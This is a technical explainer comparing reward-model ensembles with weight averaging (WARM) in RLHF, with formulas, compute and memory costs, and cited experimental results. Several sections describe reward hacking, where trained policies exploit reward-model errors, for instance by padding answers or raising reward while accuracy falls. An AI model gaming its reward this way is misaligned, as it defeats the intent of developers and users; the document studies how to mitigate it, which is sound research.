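# Combining reward models: ensembling their predictions or averaging their weights

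## Reward models and the two ways to combine them

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number instead of text. The number estimates how good a human judge would find the response. Developers rely on these estimates because no fixed test separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones, and people cannot grade every output of a training run. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make a limited number of comparisons between responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

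A reward model's score is only an estimate, so a policy trained hard enough to raise it ends up producing responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Separately trained reward models make partly different errors, so an obvious remedy is to train several and combine them. A prediction ensemble runs every model on each response and combines their scores, usually by taking the mean. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of the models' parameters, which produces a single model that does all the scoring. Weight averaging clearly takes less compute to run, but it is harder to tell how good its scores are compared with those of an ensemble of the same models.

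### Training on comparisons

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on example answers), and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer with one output. They then train the model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the labeller preferred and a response $y^-$ that the labeller rejected. The labeller may be a person or another language model instructed to judge the responses.

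A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links choices to scores. It puts the probability that a labeller prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ at

$$p(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 2 points means 88% and a lead of 4 points 98%. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the choices in the data, which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, the paper that brought weight averaging to reward models, write as

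$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which causes problems later.

Reward models trained in this way are not very accurate. Those in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) ranked between 60% and 75% of held-out pairs correctly. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement between the people who label the data. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between the human labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF.

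### Using the score to steer a policy

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No parameters change, but the responses that come out have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output, and the usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, in nats:

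$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The formula is an upper bound, and the true KL is lower when the samples repeat one another (Beirami and colleagues, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, 2024). Because KL grows only with the logarithm of N, reaching a large KL takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues stopped at N = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours.

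Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To keep the policy $\pi$ near its starting point $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, the objective includes a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$$

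In practice, training subtracts the penalty $\lambda \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y|x)]$ from each response's score. The ideal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, the error multiplies the response's weight in this expression by 7.4 when λ is 1 and by about 55 when λ is 0.5.

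Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, the KL in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The runs in *WARM* reach KL values in the hundreds. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL across the two methods because they use it so differently.

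In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL, the true quality of the responses was the same with or without the penalty, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and holds the policy back even where the reward model is right.

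### Distribution shift and reward hacking

The preference data stay fixed while the policy trains, but the policy's responses change. These responses often differ from the preference data even before training. In *WARM*, for example, variants of GPT-3 wrote the summaries in the preference data, whereas the policy is a PaLM model. Training then widens the difference. A reward model that learned to associate length or bullet points with quality may have ranked its training pairs well enough on that basis, but those pairs don't show how to score a response three times as long as any they contain. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. Within each group, the models had nearly identical accuracy on data like their training data, but their scores diverged once a policy had moved away from that data.

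Selection makes matters worse. Suppose that the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. A response chosen for its high score will then tend to have a favourable error as well, and its expected true quality, measured from the average, is only a fraction of its score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

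With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is error. Gao and colleagues work through this case and point out that it cannot fully explain their results, because independent noise shrinks gains but never turns them into losses, and they observed losses. The errors must therefore be more harmful than independent noise, at least among the responses that heavy optimisation reaches.

Their experiment has become the template for the field. Human judgements are too expensive to collect along a whole training run, so a reward model of 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. Reward models in this role go by the name of gold, control or reference reward models. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on them, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against the small ones, and recorded what the large one made of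 the results. The small model's score kept climbing. The reference score rose, reached a peak and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fit the reference score, measured from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α is the early gain and β is the rate at which exploitation reduces it. Both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

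Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the reward model's score rises but true quality does not rise, or falls. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly, for any behaviour that earns reward in a way the principal would not endorse. The effect also occurs when the standard of truth is something other than a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over the judgements of four language models. Accuracy, checked against the true answers, improved at first and later declined, while the reward kept rising.

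More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the Gao experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best reference score best-of-N could reach grew about as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for their smallest reward model) and a straight line much worse (0.571), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Their theory implies that the KL a developer can safely allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so every tenfold increase in data adds the same fixed amount. In their idealised setting, this ceiling applies to any method of using the comparisons. Combining reward models trained on the same data could therefore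 bring a policy nearer to the ceiling but could not raise it.

### The two methods defined

Let there be M reward models, the members, with parameters $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ and scores $r_1, \dots, r_M$. A prediction ensemble returns

$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \mathrm{agg}\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_M(x,y)\big)$$

where agg is the mean, the median, the minimum or some other rule. Weight averaging returns

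$$r_{\text{WA}}(x,y) = r_{\bar\phi}(x,y), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_m$$

The mean of the reward models' scores can differ from the score of a model with their mean parameters, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. With parameters (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it returns the input unchanged, so an ensemble of these two networks does too. Averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), and a network with those parameters returns zero for every input.

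Weight averaging works only if the members' parameters are compatible. In practice, compatibility comes from fine-tuning the same pretrained model. This tends to give linear mode connectivity, which means that models on the straight line between two members are at least as accurate as the interpolation of the two members' accuracies. Prediction ensembles don't need compatible parameters, so they can mix architectures and sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. They then compared pretrain ensembles, whose members differ in their pretraining, with finetune ensembles, whose members share it. Weight averaging is an option only for finetune ensembles.

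The argument for averaging either predictions or weights is that it cancels errors that differ between the reward models, though it cannot remove errors they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises this argument for prediction ensembles. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's responses, the gain from optimising against it carries over to the true reward. It also derives a rate of convergence for the average of reward models from different training runs.

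Both methods predate their use on reward models. Researchers were already studying ensembles of neural networks in the 1990s, and the reward-model papers draw on a later version, the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017). The weight averaging in *WARM* builds on the "model soups" of Wortsman and colleagues (2022), who averaged the weights of fine-tuned models. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles against reward hacking in late 2023, and *WARM* followed in January 2024. Later authors do not always distinguish the two methods. *UMM-RM* (2025), for instance, lists parameter averaging among the ensemble approaches.

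### The WARM recipe

WARM stands for Weight Averaged Reward Models. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on summarising Reddit posts, and the settings below come from that test.

1. Take one pretrained language model and fine-tune it on example answers. Theirs was PaLM-XXS, with 12,000 steps on the preferred summaries.
2. Add the output layer and train that layer alone while the rest of the network stays frozen, a step known as linear probing. Every member starts with this same layer.
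3. Run M separate fine-tunings on the same preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each run sees the data in a different order and draws its learning rate from 0.00001, 0.00004 and 0.0001, and its dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) from 0.05 and 0.1.
4. Optionally, start the runs from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning, here those at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues call this variant Baklava, after the diamond shape of the diagram.
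5. Average the final parameters of the M runs. The result serves as the reward model from then on.

The settings must make the members different enough for averaging to help but similar enough for their weights to be averaged at all, so the learning rates span a narrow range. The shared output layer also helps keep the members similar enough, since starting from a random layer tends to distort the features beneath it during fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues did start their members from random output layers, but they combined only the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute, but dropped this approach because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar.

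For the main experiments, ten reward models were trained and ranked by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons from a shifted distribution, and the weights of the best M were averaged. Anyone repeating this procedure needs a similar labelled set. Accuracy measured afterwards on the same set will be somewhat inflated, though a prediction ensemble of the same models has the same advantage.

### One example, and the problem of a common zero

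Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 3, 2 and −1. Response B gets 1 from each.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | A |
| Median | 2 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | 1 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.37 | 1 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.11 | 1 | B |

The last three rules are conservative, meaning that they lower a response's score when the members disagree. (The variance here is calculated by dividing by three, the number of members, as in the formula of Coste and colleagues.) The weight on the variance can be chosen freely, and in this example B wins if the weight exceeds about 0.12. Coste and colleagues argue for caution because, with a mean, the policy can exploit a single member that overrates a response, whereas the minimum fails only if every member overrates it. But if the third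 member's score for A is wrong, the conservative rules discard the better response. Experiments are needed to show which of these happens more often.

The results in the table also depend on a score of zero meaning the same thing for all three members, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee. Adding 10 to both of the third member's scores makes them 9 for A and 11 for B. B still leads by 2, so the loss is unchanged, but the minimum is now 2 for A and 1 for B, and the choice flips to A. The choice based on the mean minus one standard deviation also flips to A. Subtracting 5 from both of the first member's original scores instead flips the median's choice from A to B. Only the choice based on the mean is unaffected by such shifts, because they change the mean score of both responses by the same amount.

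Eisenstein and colleagues state the problem in general form. For any reward model $r$, the model $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits the data equally well, whatever constant C(x) it adds for each prompt. With one reward model the constant is harmless, since best-of-N compares responses only within a prompt and the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective cancels it out. With several, each fine-tuning may settle on constants of its own, and then the minimum and the median of their scores are meaningless. The remedy is a small extra term in the loss:

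$$L_{\text{reg}}(r) = L(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

With η small and positive, the term pulls the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero. Shifting both scores equally does not affect their difference, so the members can reduce this penalty without changing how they rank responses. (*Helping or Herding?* prints the term with a plus sign next to a log-likelihood to be maximised; as a penalty, it has to be subtracted there, or added to a loss as here.) Gao and colleagues also recentred their reward models so that the starting policy's average reward was zero, but that removes one constant per model, not one per prompt. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, have no free constant and need no adjustment.

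A weight-averaged model avoids the difficulty because merging the parameters leaves no separate scores to line up. The table has no row for it because its scores for A and B cannot be calculated from the six numbers, only by running the merged network. If it behaves like the mean of its members, it will choose A. Whichever response it chooses, it returns one number per response and no spread, so it cannot show the disagreement that an ensemble could have reported from the third member's −1. Ramé and colleagues count this among the limitations of their method.

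## What each method costs in training, memory and inference

Both methods need M fine-tuned reward models, so training takes the same compute for both. At inference, a prediction ensemble needs M times the memory and compute of a weight-averaged model. Ramé and colleagues argue that this makes ensembles poorly suited to current practice because developers are moving to larger reward models, which perform better.

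A five-member ensemble does five times the scoring of a single model, but the total compute for a training run grows by less than that because scoring is only part of the work. The members do not depend on one another, so they can train in parallel on separate machines and later score the same response in parallel. With five times the hardware, the ensemble returns its score about as quickly as a single model, though it still uses five times the compute for scoring.

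### Training the members

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters. A training update takes about 6P, with 2P for the forward pass and 4P for the backward pass. Training on a response therefore takes about three times as much compute as scoring it.

By this rule, training the members can take far more compute than using them. In *WARM*, each member trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 128. If a batch holds 128 comparisons with two responses each, each member processed 2.56 million responses, counting repeats, which takes as much compute as 7.7 million forward passes. Training six members takes the equivalent of about 46 million passes. The policy with the highest win rate in the paper came from 3,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 128 responses each, so the reward model scored about 448,000 responses. A prediction ensemble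 of the same six members would have needed five extra passes per response, or about 2.2 million in all.

Weight averaging therefore saved compute equal to about 5% of that already used to train the members. This is a rough estimate from the published settings, and it assumes texts of similar length in both stages. It also leaves out the compute used to train the four weakest members, which were not part of the average of six.

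On the same assumptions, the extra scoring would use as much compute as training only after about twenty such runs. Averaging weights therefore saves little compute for a developer who trains only one policy. It saves more for a developer who repeats the run with many settings of the KL penalty, or who uses best-of-N to answer users. With N = 1,000, the extra scoring uses as much compute as the training did after about 9,000 prompts.

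Averaging several checkpoints of a single run, an option that Ramé and colleagues dropped, would require one training run instead of M. They tested it by interpolating between the weights after 8,000 and 10,000 steps. On their shifted test set, the merged model was less accurate than models merged from two separate runs, but by less than a percentage point. All the accuracies they plotted in this comparison, for single and merged models, lie between 75.8% and 76.5%. With such a small gap and only one pair of checkpoints, the result is a reason to prefer separate runs when a developer has the compute for them, but it doesn't rule out checkpoint averaging for a developer who can train only once.

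Pretrain ensembles take the most compute to train. Eisenstein and colleagues call them expensive to train, even though their T5 models had at most 3 billion parameters. They released all 15 pretrained checkpoints, so other researchers can build such ensembles at these sizes with only fine-tuning. For a large modern model, repeating the pretraining five times just for reward models would be hard to justify. A developer could more plausibly start from several existing models by different makers. Neither kind of ensemble allows weight averaging, so every member must still be run at inference.

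### Memory

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory. An ensemble of five such models needs 70 GB, while averaging their weights produces a single model that needs 14 GB. These figures exclude the working memory a model uses to process text.

The difference is smaller relative to the memory used by a whole reinforcement learning run. Networks in training need far more memory than reward models, typically 16 bytes per parameter, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Suppose the policy has 7 billion parameters and trains together with a value network of the same size, which predicts the reward a response will get. Each needs 112 GB. A frozen copy of the starting policy, used for the KL penalty, adds 14 GB. With one 14 GB reward model, the total is 252 GB. With five, it is 308 GB, or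 22% more.

On fixed hardware, however, even a modest increase in memory use can make a run impossible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, trained ensembles of three reward models based on Llama-7B. By the arithmetic above, three such members take 42 GB, 28 GB more than one. They used the full ensemble for best-of-N but reported that they could not run PPO with it, because that would have required keeping several reward models in memory during training.

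A developer can work around such a limit by loading the members one after another, which adds delay, or by placing them on a separate server, which adds hardware. Storing their weights at 8 bits halves the 70 GB to 35 GB but may change the scores slightly. A weight-averaged model fits wherever a single reward model fits. This memory saving applies from the first run, while the compute saving builds up slowly.

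### Compute per response

The relative increase in compute from a prediction ensemble depends on how much other work the run does. Suppose every network has P parameters. Reinforcement learning with a value network then takes four forward passes per token, at 2P operations each: the policy generates the token, the frozen starting policy supplies the probability for the KL penalty, the reward model scores the text, and the value network makes its prediction. Updating the policy and the value network takes another 6P each, for a total of 20P. Each additional reward model adds 2P.

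Some algorithms don't use a value network and instead, for instance, compare several responses to the same prompt. This removes 8P. Best-of-N needs only generation and scoring.

| Use of the reward | One model, or a weight average | Two members | Five members | Ten members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a value network | 20P | 22P | 28P | 38P |
| Reinforcement learning without one | 12P | 14P | 20P | 30P |
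| Best-of-N | 4P | 6P | 12P | 22P |

Using five reward models instead of one raises compute by 40% in the first row and by 67% in the second, and triples it in the third. Weight averaging therefore saves the most compute in best-of-N, where scoring accounts for half the compute even with a single reward model.

These illustrative calculations treat prompt tokens like response tokens, leave out the extra compute for attention over long texts and assume one update per response. PPO often makes several updates on the same batch. With two updates, the total in the first row is 32P for one reward model and 40P for five, so the ensemble adds only 25%.

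The assumption of equal sizes matters more, because an ensemble adds proportionally more compute when the reward models are larger relative to the policy. In *WARM*, the policy and the value network were PaLM-XS models, larger than the PaLM-XXS reward models. If they were four times as large, using five reward models instead of one would add about 11% to the compute of a run with a value network. But Eisenstein and colleagues trained a T5 policy with 770 million parameters against reward models with up to 3 billion. When the reward models are four times the size of the policy and the value network, using five instead of one multiplies the total compute by 2.2, and the reward models account for most of it.

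When generation is the slow part, ensembling predictions increases running time by less than it increases the number of operations. A policy generates its response one token at a time, and each token requires reading all the policy's weights from memory. A reward model processes the finished response in one pass, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. If, for example, generation takes ten times as long per operation as everything else, five members lengthen a reinforcement learning step with a value network by about 21%, although they add 40% more operations. Best-of-N takes about 36% longer, although it needs three times as many operations. Ramé and colleagues nevertheless limited their prediction ensembles to two members for computational reasons.

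### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

Between M complete models and a single merged one, there are designs whose members share most of their weights. Zhang and colleagues compared two of them with a full ensemble. One has a single backbone, which is the whole network below the output layer, and gives each member an output layer of its own, known as a head. The other also gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to the backbone's weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter learns two thin matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the member uses

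$$W' = W + A_1A_2$$

while $W$ itself stays frozen. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, for example, has 16.8 million entries. If $A_1$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A_2$ is 8 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

In the comparison of training, memory and inference below, P is the number of parameters in the backbone, h the number in a head, and a the number in one member's adapters. The parameter counts for the three ensembles are from Zhang and colleagues, with the notation changed.

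| Design | Parameters in memory | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full prediction ensemble | M(P + h) | M |
| LoRA members | P + M(h + a) | M |
| Shared backbone with M heads | P + Mh | 1 |
| Weight averaging | P + h | 1 |

The last column shows a limit of the LoRA design, which solves the memory problem but leaves the number of operations almost unchanged. The members share one stored backbone, but their adapters change what its layers compute, so each member needs its own forward pass. Zhang and colleagues reported no timings, so their experiments do not show how much time the design saves in practice.

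The experiments used three members per design and responses from a fine-tuned Llama-7B. GPT-4 judged how often a response was better than one from a GPT-3 baseline. In best-of-N with N at 50, 100 and 200, the full ensemble and the LoRA ensemble did best, and all the ensembles did better than a single reward model. Among the designs that could run in PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations scored out of 10, policies trained with LoRA members averaged 4.35 and those trained with separate heads 4.20. The stated margins are 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference may be due to chance. The table also gives 4.16 for the full ensemble, but this score is best left out of the comparison because, according to the text, every entry is a PPO-trained model and PPO with the full ensemble was impossible.

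LoRA did not work well when Zhang and colleagues applied it to a backbone that had never been trained to predict rewards. They therefore first fine-tuned the whole backbone on a noisy preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on human preferences. Training takes little compute because it requires only one full fine-tuning and M small ones. The other designs learned from the same two datasets, but only the LoRA members used the human preferences in a separate final stage, which could account for some of their advantage.

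*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed et al., 2024) also uses separate heads on a shared backbone and, according to Zhang and colleagues, got results similar to those of a full ensemble. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai et al., 2023) also builds its ensemble from LoRA members, and uses it to penalise uncertain rewards.

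Separate heads cost almost nothing, but for the mean score they also add nothing at inference. A head multiplies the backbone's output $f(x,y)$ by a vector of weights $w_m$, and the mean of M such products is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^\top f(x,y) = \bar{w}^\top f(x,y), \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m$$

For heads on a shared backbone, the mean of their scores is exactly the score of one head with the average weights, so averaging the predictions and averaging the weights are the same operation. If such an ensemble outperforms a single reward model when it uses the mean, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the improvement must come from how the heads and the backbone trained together, or from chance. Separate heads are useful at inference only for rules other than the mean, such as the minimum, or for measuring disagreement.

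Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used this design to measure disagreement. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, as a reward model, then froze its backbone, added nine heads to the original one and trained all ten. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this last step trained only 20,480 parameters. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB on disk, the same as a single reward model. They estimate from the size of one model that ten full reward models would take up roughly 90 GB.

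The training times differ almost as much. On four GPUs, the first reward model took 51 hours to train and the ten heads took another 7. Ten full members would have taken about 510 hours at the same rate. The heads took less time partly because they trained for 2,060 steps rather than 4,125, but each step was also about 3.6 times as fast. The rule of thumb predicts a factor of 3 per step, since a frozen backbone needs the forward pass (2P) but no backward pass (4P).

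The ten heads in this design lack variety. They all work from the same frozen features, so if those features don't capture that a response is off topic, no head can correct for it. With the features fixed, the loss is also convex in each head's weights, so heads trained long enough on the same data will tend towards the same scores. The differences between them therefore depend heavily on their starting weights and on when training stops. Ten full fine-tunings take 90 GB instead of 9.34 GB, but they can end up with different features as well as different heads.

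### Training one model on the ensemble's judgements

A developer can also use distillation, which means running the ensemble once to label a set of responses and then training a single reward model to reproduce those labels. Labelling takes 2P operations per token for each member, and training the new model takes 6P. With five members of equal size, one pass over the data takes 16P operations per token, in addition to the compute used to train the members. The new model takes no more compute to run than a weight-averaged one.

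Weight averaging takes much less work than distillation, since merging the parameters requires no data or further training. But distillation works with any prediction ensemble, so it can draw on the more varied errors of a pretrain ensemble while still producing a single model. The responses used for distillation need no human labels, so a developer can include responses from the policy that the reward model will later score. However, the new model is trained to match the ensemble's scores only on the responses in its training data, so its scores may differ from the ensemble's when the policy produces something different.

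Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), a series of open reward models, uses a related approach. A group of language model judges labelled preference data, and single reward models then learned from these labels. The judges need compute once for each comparison in the dataset, but not when the reward models score a policy's responses.

### Spending the same budget on a larger model

The compute and memory for a prediction ensemble could instead be used for one larger reward model. Readers can check which is better in the appendix tables of Eisenstein and colleagues. Five T5-large members have 3.85 billion parameters in total, compared with 3 billion for a single T5-XL, and five T5-base members have 1.1 billion, compared with 770 million for a single T5-large. The ensemble therefore uses more compute and memory at inference in both comparisons.

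The table shows best-of-N results, with N = 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and N = 32 for an assistant's answers. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a larger reference reward model, T5-XXL, scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy. The ensembles use the mean of their members' predictions.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, assistant |
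|---|---|---|---|
| Five T5-base, finetune ensemble | 1.1 billion | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Five T5-base, pretrain ensemble | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One T5-large | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five T5-large, finetune ensemble | 3.85 billion | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five T5-large, pretrain ensemble | 3.85 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One T5-XL | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

At the smaller sizes, the single larger model always does better, by more than 7 points on summaries. At the larger sizes, one T5-XL is clearly better than the finetune ensemble on summaries and about equal on assistant answers. The pretrain ensemble matches the T5-XL on summaries and does slightly better on assistant answers.

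Results were similar with reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of the KL penalty and report the average score the reference reward model gave each policy. On summaries, the best score was 2.04 with the T5-large pretrain ensemble, 1.73 with a single T5-XL and 1.66 with the T5-large finetune ensemble. On assistant answers, the best scores were 2.32 with T5-XL, 2.29 with the pretrain ensemble and 2.20 with the finetune ensemble. The tables do not list the policies' KL, and the same penalty can lead to different KL with different reward models, so small gaps mean little. The T5-XXL reference model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may share some of their errors.

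Still, the finetune ensemble of T5-large models did worse than the single T5-XL in all four comparisons, narrowly in three of them, despite having more parameters. Only the pretrain ensemble was competitive with T5-XL, and it required five pretraining runs. This weakens the case for a finetune ensemble when a larger pretrained model is available, and it supports the view of Ramé and colleagues that inference compute is better used on a larger model.

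In best-of-N, the extra compute used by an ensemble could instead go to more samples. By the arithmetic above, generating 64 responses and scoring them with five members takes as much compute as generating and scoring 192 with one reward model of the same size. However, with more samples, the selected response is more likely to score highly because of that one model's errors, which is a form of reward hacking.

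Weight averaging could improve a larger reward model without adding computation at inference. A finetune ensemble of five T5-XL models, with 15 billion parameters in total, reached win rates of 87.3% on summaries and 80.5% on assistant answers. If the average of their weights scored responses as well as the ensemble did, a single model with 3 billion parameters would match these results. The T5-large finetune ensemble, with 3.85 billion parameters, reached 81.4% and 77.6%. Fine-tuning the five T5-XL members would take about four times as much compute as fine-tuning the T5-large members. Eisenstein and colleagues did not average any weights, so the merged model's performance is a projection.

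## Theory: when averaged weights act like averaged predictions

A merged model can replace an ensemble of its members if their weights are close together. The two methods then give almost the same scores, so weight averaging reduces error about as much as ensembling does. Some researchers also argue that weight averaging should do better than ensembling on unfamiliar responses. Their argument relies on a very simplified model of how networks learn, and by the same algebra, weight averaging could also do worse.

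### What averaging predictions does to error

Take a pair of responses, and let a member's error be the amount by which it misjudges the lead of one over the other. (The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only leads, so an error in a single score has no clear meaning.) Suppose each member's error has variance $s^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$. The variance of the sum of M errors consists of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances of $cs^2$ each. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean's error:

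$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + c\,\frac{M-1}{M}\right)$$

The table shows the share of a single member's variance that remains.

| Correlation c | One member | Five members | Ten members | Limit for large M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five members removes about a third of the variance, and adding five more removes very little. At a correlation of 0.2, five members leave less variance than any number would at 0.6. Beyond the first few members, a developer therefore gains more from making the errors less correlated than from adding members.

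If the better response truly leads by 1 point and each member's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a single member ranks the pair wrongly 25% of the time. Averaging the predictions of five members reduces this to 21% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to 13% if the correlation is 0.2. These figures apply to responses chosen without regard to their scores, so we can infer little from them about responses that a policy has found by searching for high scores.

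The formula also leaves out bias, the error that would remain after averaging over every possible training run. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a paper on image classifiers that preceded *WARM*, include it in a formula for the expected squared error of an averaged model:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\mathrm{var}}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{cov} + O(\Delta^2)$$

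Together, the variance and covariance terms equal the formula above, with $\mathrm{var} = s^2$ and $\mathrm{cov} = cs^2$. Δ is the largest distance between a member's weights and the averaged weights. A prediction ensemble has the same error without the Δ term, and neither method reduces the bias.

The 2022 paper links variance and bias to different kinds of distribution shift. If the inputs change but the rule for judging them stays the same, variance rises because the training data constrain the models less on unfamiliar inputs, and combining members helps. If the rule itself changes, bias rises and combining members doesn't help. For example, Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but has the opposite association in the test. Inputs unlike anything in the training data can also add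 bias.

A policy in training can cause both problems. If it starts writing about topics that the preference data rarely cover, the members' scores may vary widely, and averaging reduces that variation. If it pads its answers and the preference data favour long ones, every member may score the padded answers too highly. The formula assumes squared error and noise-free labels, so it applies only roughly to reward models trained on noisy comparisons.

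### Why nearby weights give nearly the same scores

Let $\delta_m = \phi_m - \bar\phi$ be the difference between a member's weights and the average. A Taylor expansion around the average gives the member's score as

$$r_m = r_{\text{WA}} + \nabla r^\top \delta_m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m + \dots$$

where $\nabla r$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, taken at the average. The differences $\delta_m$ add up to zero, so the first-order terms cancel in the mean over members. What remains is

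$$r_{\text{ens}} - r_{\text{WA}} \approx \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

The gap therefore shrinks with the square of the distance between members, so halving the distance cuts the gap to about a quarter.

A tiny network with two parameters shows the effect. Let $r(x) = b\,\max(0, ax)$, and score the input $x = 2$.

| Members (a, b) | Mean of predictions | Averaged model |
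|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9) | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.8) | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

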